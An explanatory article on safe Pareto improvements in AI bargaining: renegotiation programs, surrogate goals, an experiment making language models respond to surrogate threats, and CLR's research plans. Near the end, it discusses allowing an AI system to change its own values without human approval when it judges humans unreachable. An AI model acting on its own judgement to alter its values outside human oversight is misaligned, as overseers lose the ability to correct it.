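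Theorem 3 considers any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. If each player adds its projection to its set, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its PMM payoff. The setting already assumes that the players know one another's payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read one another's programs, all of which finish running. The theorem adds four more conditions:

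- The available actions are continuous, or the players can randomize jointly, so that the projections are never empty.
- The selection function is transitive. If the players add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one it would have picked, its new choice is also at least as good for everyone.
- Players are certain that a program which never renegotiates will respond to a renegotiation program as it would to that program's default. This is Assumption 8(i), and it resembles the assumption behind Proposition 2.
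- Players are certain that adding the projection won't be punished. The opponent's set must contain everything it would have contained otherwise, and any additions to it must come from the projection. This is Assumption 8(ii).

Player 1 never does worse by adding its projection to its set, whichever program it thinks player 2 might submit. If player 2's set contains nothing from the projection, the addition makes no difference. If player 2's set overlaps with the projection and the players would otherwise have failed to agree, they now reach an outcome in the projection, which is at least as good for both. If they would have agreed anyway, transitivity ensures that the new agreement is no worse for either. The same reasoning applies to player 2. The theorem follows because, once both have added their projections, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each player at least its PMM payoff.

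This shows that adding the projection never hurts, but a player may be certain that it won't help either. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players choose the larger set in such cases. Without that assumption, the players could remain in the original equilibrium. But if they would otherwise get 0, 0, even a small chance that player 2 accepts 1, 1 gives player 1 a reason to add its projection, as long as nobody punishes player 1 for adding it.

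The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown in the 1990s that players who talk before a game get at least their PMM payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but not necessarily if their beliefs about those strategies may be wrong. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal of descending offers also secures this minimum when both sides use it. Theorem 3 holds even when such beliefs are mistaken and shows that each side has its own reason to take part, though only under the assumptions above.

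### Why the guarantee goes no further

The PMM can be no better than giving in completely. Macé and colleagues describe two countries contesting a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 50. The efficient outcomes are the possible divisions of the territory, including those that give one country everything, so the PMM for each country is 0, the same as it would get by handing over the whole territory. Both countries avoid a loss of 50, but neither is guaranteed any share of the territory. In the Chicken game used earlier, the guarantee would raise each side's payoff from a collision from 0 to 1, which is what a player gets by Swerving against Dare.

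The guarantee is therefore most valuable when conflict is much worse than surrender. If two nuclear powers would both rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out annihilation. It helps much less when a side finds surrender almost as bad as war.

A player could offer more than its projection, but it might then lose a better deal. Suppose player 2 would have accepted slot 1, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 1 also offers the coin flip worth 2 to each, player 2 has a reason to remove slot 1 from its own set and hold out for the coin flip. The projection avoids this because it never gives player 2 more than the higher of its PMM payoff and what it would have got anyway.

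More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. Suppose the players renegotiate many times, and each round has to leave both better off than the last. If each player expects the other to concede a little more each time and to offer nearly everything in the final round, each does best by making only tiny concessions along the way, and both end up barely above the PMM. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist for any number of rounds in a broad class of bargaining problems and satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3.

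This limit applies to what players can guarantee by choosing their programs separately. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who commit jointly before they play. Their method replaces a game with a "token game" that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In one version of Chicken, both players get −9 if both Dare. If one Dares and the other Swerves, the one who Dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also Concede, which it would never choose on its own, but which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 if player 1 Dares.

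The players agree to use the words "Dare" and "Swerve" only as tokens, which determine what they actually do. If player 1 picks the Dare token and player 2 picks the Swerve token, player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both pick Dare, they randomize between a real collision and both Swerving, and each gets −2 on average. Every outcome is at least as good for both players as the one it replaces, even when they would have avoided a collision anyway. But the method relies on joint commitments and on the players treating the token game like the original, so it does not provide another proof of Theorem 3.

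### The flaw in the no-punishment argument

Macé and colleagues called the theorem's assumptions about beliefs mild. They argued that player 2 has no incentive to punish player 1 for adding its projection, because whatever set player 2 announces, the projection adds no outcome that is better for player 2 and worse for player 1 than the one they would otherwise have reached.

The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden found a problem with this argument, and DiGiovanni acknowledges the problem in the agenda. Player 1's program offers the fallback to any opponent that uses set-valued renegotiation, however few outcomes that opponent will accept. Player 2 therefore has less to lose by taking a tougher stance. The argument assumed that player 2's set was fixed, but the fallback can change which set player 2 wants to announce.

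In the Scheduling Game, for example, suppose player 2 can either accept the coin flip, which gives each player 2, or insist on slot 2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3 if it succeeds. Player 2 has to choose one policy for all opponents of a certain kind, and thinks insisting will succeed with probability *q*. If failure means no meeting, insisting has an expected payoff of 3*q*, so it beats the coin flip only if *q* is above 2/3. If player 1 offers the PMM as a fallback, failure gives player 2 a payoff of 1. Insisting then has an expected payoff of 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, so it beats the coin flip whenever *q* is above 1/2.

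For example, if *q* is 0.6, insisting is worth 1.8 to player 2 without the fallback and 2.2 with it. The fallback leads player 2 to stop accepting the coin flip. Player 1 would have got 2 but now gets 1, whether it gives in or falls back on the PMM. Player 2 has acted out of self-interest, but it has removed an outcome from its set because of player 1's offer, which Assumption 8(ii) rules out.

Theorem 3 still holds, so the guarantee follows if players are certain that nobody will punish them for adding their projections. Some beliefs satisfy that condition, such as certainty that the opponent's set doesn't depend on one's own. But the argument that sensible players would generally hold such beliefs no longer works, and without it the theorem gives much weaker grounds for expecting players to adopt these programs.

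The proposed repair is a conditional offer, in which player 1 would add its projection only if player 2's set is at least as favourable to player 1 as it would have been without the offer. In the example, a player 2 with *q* at 0.6 would lose the fallback by insisting, so insisting would again be worth 1.8 and player 2 would accept the coin flip. A player 2 with *q* at 0.8 would have insisted anyway, since insisting is worth 2.4 even without the fallback. It would keep the fallback, so the two players would still avoid getting 0 if they failed to agree.

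Player 1's program would have to work out how player 2's program would have responded to a different program. The model allows this because the programs can read each other. DiGiovanni writes that the repair appears straightforward but still needs formal confirmation, and they do not appear to have published a revised proof.

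## When each side would agree, and how the option could be lost

By definition, an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as their original strategies would. An agent may still refuse to join one if it expects its willingness to change how the other side bargains. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes three risks that could put it off:

- The other side joins the SPI and bargains harder, because a breakdown would now cost it less.
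- The other side stays out of the SPI and bargains harder against an agent that is willing to use one.
- Both sides are willing to use an SPI but insist on different ones.

Theorem 3 avoids all three, but partly by assumption. Pareto meet projections give the players an SPI they can both accept. The theorem's assumptions about beliefs rule out the possibility that an opponent who doesn't participate bargains harder. Whether a participant bargains harder depends on how it originally chose its demand.

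### Keeping demands the same

An SPI can make an agent bargain less cautiously, just as insurance can make people less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose an agent can demand 50 per cent of a prize, which the other side will certainly accept, or 60 per cent, which the other side accepts with probability 0.8. If a breakdown leaves the agent with nothing, the higher demand is worth 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average, so the agent asks for 50. If an SPI makes a breakdown worth 20, the higher demand is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so the agent asks for 60.

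A renegotiation program makes the same demand as the default program inside it, but its owner may have chosen a more aggressive default because renegotiation was available. A counterpart that foresees this will want assurance before it joins, and DiGiovanni suggests two forms of assurance. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same as it would have if the other side had not taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

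An agent that has to choose its demand before it learns whether the other side will join can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni gives the case of an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 had it known that the other side would stay out. The agent in the calculation above behaves like this if it expects the other side to join. It satisfies the first condition because its demand does not depend on the other side's actual choice, but it violates the second because its expectation about that choice raised the demand from 50 to 60.

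Under participation independence, a counterpart that joins faces the same demand as if it had refused, so joining can't weaken its position. Renegotiation programs satisfy this condition automatically when players choose their programs independently, as in Theorem 3.

DiGiovanni finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. It may matter because the other side could still stay out after the agent has demanded 60. There would then be a one in five chance of a full-scale conflict that would not have happened if nobody had planned to use an SPI. Participation independence does not rule this out, because it compares joining with refusing, not with a world in which SPIs were never available. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, because it may require developers to plan the order of their decisions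 more carefully.

### Surrogate goals

Another kind of SPI changes what an agent cares about by giving it a surrogate goal. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann describes a surrogate goal as a "honeypot", something meaningless that draws threats away from what the agent originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at CLR in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

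*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out that threat, Bob loses nothing.

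To achieve this, an agent needs only a suitable policy for responding to threats, not new preferences. In his agenda, which draws on joint work with Mia Taylor, Nathaniel Sauerberg, Julian Stastny and Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni calls the required property concession equivalence. A policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out.

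For example, suppose the threatener would lose 11 by carrying out the original threat and 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat, so α is 1.1. The target yields equally often to both. The threatener gains the same from either threat if it works and loses less from the surrogate if it fails, so it prefers the surrogate. If the target yields half the time, and the threatener gains 20 when it does, the original threat is worth 4.5 to the threatener on average and the surrogate is worth 5.

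The difference in cost also compensates a threatener that doesn't fully trust the arrangement. In the example, it would still choose the surrogate threat if it put the chance of that threat succeeding at 49 per cent, but not at 48. A higher α allows for more distrust but also makes threatening more profitable. DiGiovanni therefore describes this as an approximate SPI, in which the threatener might raise its demands very slightly.

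Private information makes it harder to choose α. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers threateners who alone know how much a threat would harm them, for instance by damaging their reputation. If burning money would cost Alice 13 and Bob didn't know this, she would go back to the advertisements. Bob could raise α enough to deflect her, but this would give other threateners an unnecessary advantage and so conflict with threatener-neutrality, Baumann's term for the aim of making surrogate goals neither good nor bad for the threatener. That idea was one inspiration for foreknowledge independence.

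### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested ways of getting a language model to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. They knew of no earlier experiments on SPIs. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

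They compared four methods:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- A three-step procedure uses separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation.
- A variant of that procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

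Separate conversations help because the model that decides whether to give in sees only the ordinary threat, so it can't reason that burning money wouldn't harm the user.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse.

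Oesterheld and colleagues also used 1,216 scenarios without threats to check whether the models had started protecting money from being burned in general. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. When models reasoned before answering, the simple prompt changed their choices by slightly more than 5 points and fine-tuning by about 9. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects.

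The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and it refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure yielded valid responses in only 55 of 101 scenarios. Even strong models initially gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against this. The models could only give in or refuse. The experiment also did not test whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal, or whether the party holding that goal would start making tougher demands.

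### Why the order of commitments matters

Suppose Bob plans to give his agent a surrogate goal next year. He publicly commits today never to leave the market, because he expects Alice to burn money instead of attacking his business. The plan makes Bob tougher, which violates foreknowledge independence and gives Alice a reason not to cooperate with it. If the agent already had the goal and made the decision itself, it would count the burned money as a real loss, so the goal would give it no reason to be tougher.

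For this reason, DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. Oesterheld has similarly pointed out that someone who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might already be training their systems differently because they are counting on that protection.

The order of decisions also matters for what Oesterheld calls the justification gap. An SPI may be better than the default but not better than some third option. For example, Bob may be better off with a surrogate goal than with his original agent, but better off still with an agent that ignores threats.

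DiGiovanni's answer is renegotiation, because Bob could add it to that agent as well. Oesterheld has discussed a related answer, decision factorization, which separates the decision to adopt a surrogate goal from later decisions about other commitments. Neither answer shows that each side would choose to take part.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes the agent has it, which may require inspecting closely how the agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study SPIs that rely instead on promises that others can check by watching what the players do. Courts could enforce such promises, or players could keep them to protect their reputations. The players can also be people who make their own decisions, with no representative to inspect.

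In one example, melting sea ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and they dispute part of it. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's territory, but neither would by default because a country that did so alone would face international outrage. The countries agree to play a token game, like the one described earlier for Chicken, in which their choices of "navy" or "announcement" determine a lottery.

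| Tokens chosen | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, which preserves the structure of the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's paper gives −5.5 for two navies, but the formula requires −4, which the countries could achieve with equal chances of war and joint control. To produce payoffs of 5 and 2, they hold a lottery for the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The country that chose the navy token has a two-thirds chance of winning.

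Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no token game of this kind exists for two players if two or more of the payoff pairs they might reach by default are already Pareto-efficient. In the Chicken game used earlier, the outcomes worth 3, 1 and 1, 3 are both efficient, so the agreement can't change them. Each player's new payoffs must be a linear function of the old ones, and a linear function that keeps two different payoffs the same keeps them all the same, so the collision is still worth 0. Renegotiation can improve the collision without changing the other outcomes, but it requires programs that can read each other.

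Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament, in which players promise not to take certain actions. Deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A third approach requires all players first to credibly reveal what they would have done, and then to agree to act on that information. An SPI then exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains possible after the players rule out actions that are always worse than some alternative.

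### What remains unproved

Theorem 3 assumes that players commit independently. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need this assumption, but says this needs a more careful check. An agent that commits first might announce its commitment to influence the other side. Advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself. If SPIs turn out to be harder to motivate when one side moves first, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to use one.

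It is also uncertain how agents that opt out would behave. Finnveden and James Faville raised a problem that remains even if the conditional offer answers Finnveden's objection. To avoid being exploited, agents may base their demands only on crude signals, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. An agent that has opted out could therefore bargain harder against every SPI user.

A third difficulty is verifying what an agent would have done otherwise. In a program game, one program can work out how another would respond to a different opponent. No one can test a government or company against hypothetical opponents like this, and two sides may disagree about what its past behaviour implies. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem. If a principal gives an AI system a surrogate goal and delegates all the bargaining to it, other agents might only need to verify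 the change of goal. CLR plans to investigate whether this would work.

### How people or AI systems could lose the option

SPI lock-out occurs when an early decision by people or AI systems removes the option or the incentive to use an SPI later. Hasty commitments could remove the incentive, for example if an agent sets aggressive demands before adopting a surrogate goal. Other decisions could make an SPI impossible even if everyone wanted one.

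DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that forbids its AI system from changing its own values without human approval. The rule is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but it also bans surrogate goals that humans have not approved. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't possibly consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment. That depends on the system correctly judging that it can't reach anyone and that the new goal is a surrogate goal.

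DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but he isn't overwhelmingly confident. The systems might also adopt SPIs too late, after a conflict has begun. The agenda gives less weight to this concern because asking developers to keep an option open is less controversial than asking them to prioritize using it.

### CLR's plans

CLR's first workstream is to test current models for behaviour that could lead to lock-out. A model might endorse an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, fail to suggest an SPI that would clearly help, or reject one because it has misunderstood the other side's incentives. The tests would begin with conversations and progress to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a workflow for the tests and a rough account of which failures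 are unambiguously bad.

These tests examine whether a model would preserve the option, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' experiment examined whether developers can give a model a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may be rare and that results from current models may not apply to later ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that attempts to correct the failures could backfire, for instance by making models delay commitments that would have supported SPIs.

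The second workstream combines research on incentives and lock-out with a pitch to technical staff at AI companies. CLR hopes to compile a checklist of risk factors that people and AI systems could consult before making commitments. The pitch would discuss historical precedents, such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. For now, CLR wants companies to preserve the option of using SPIs where this takes little effort, and does not want to push for burdensome changes in training.

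In the third workstream, CLR is preparing for AI systems to take over some of the research. DiGiovanni's anecdotal judgement in April 2026 was that the models then available were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they helped with some tasks. CLR is developing a benchmark with tasks such as finding errors in theoretical claims and reproducing unpublished results. It plans to keep the benchmark internal for now, because training on it might advance models' general conceptual reasoning.

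### Leaving the problem to AI systems

A commenter on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* suggested leaving most of these problems to AI systems. The commenter expected such systems to be good at technical problems in bargaining, to have strong reasons to solve them, and to know more about the situation they faced.

DiGiovanni agreed in 2023 that people could safely defer some of the work, but argued that they needed to understand the default risk to decide how cautiously to deploy AI systems, including systems that do what their developers intend. Such a system might follow a decision theory that makes a dangerous gamble look rational, even though its developers would reject the gamble. People may also need to start working early on how to make cooperative commitments credible. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni accepts more of the commenter's point and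 plans to delegate less urgent questions to AI systems, but still wants people to work on lock-out now.

DiGiovanni has also written about the wisdom that aligned AI systems would need before making irreversible decisions. The argument concerns questions such as which decision theory to follow or how to reason about what another agent would have done. These questions affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake but have no clear objective test. The first systems to take them over could pass poor starting assumptions on to their successors. In a comment, DiGiovanni says people often expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to converge on the same answers, but disagrees.

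If the answers converge, early mistakes matter less, unless someone has already acted on them irreversibly. If they don't, human researchers have no objective test for their own answers either, which limits how much they can settle in advance. DiGiovanni's minimum proposal in 2023 was to instruct AI systems to be cautious about difficult problems in decision theory when they might have to act without consulting people. The people writing those instructions would still need to know which decisions are dangerous.
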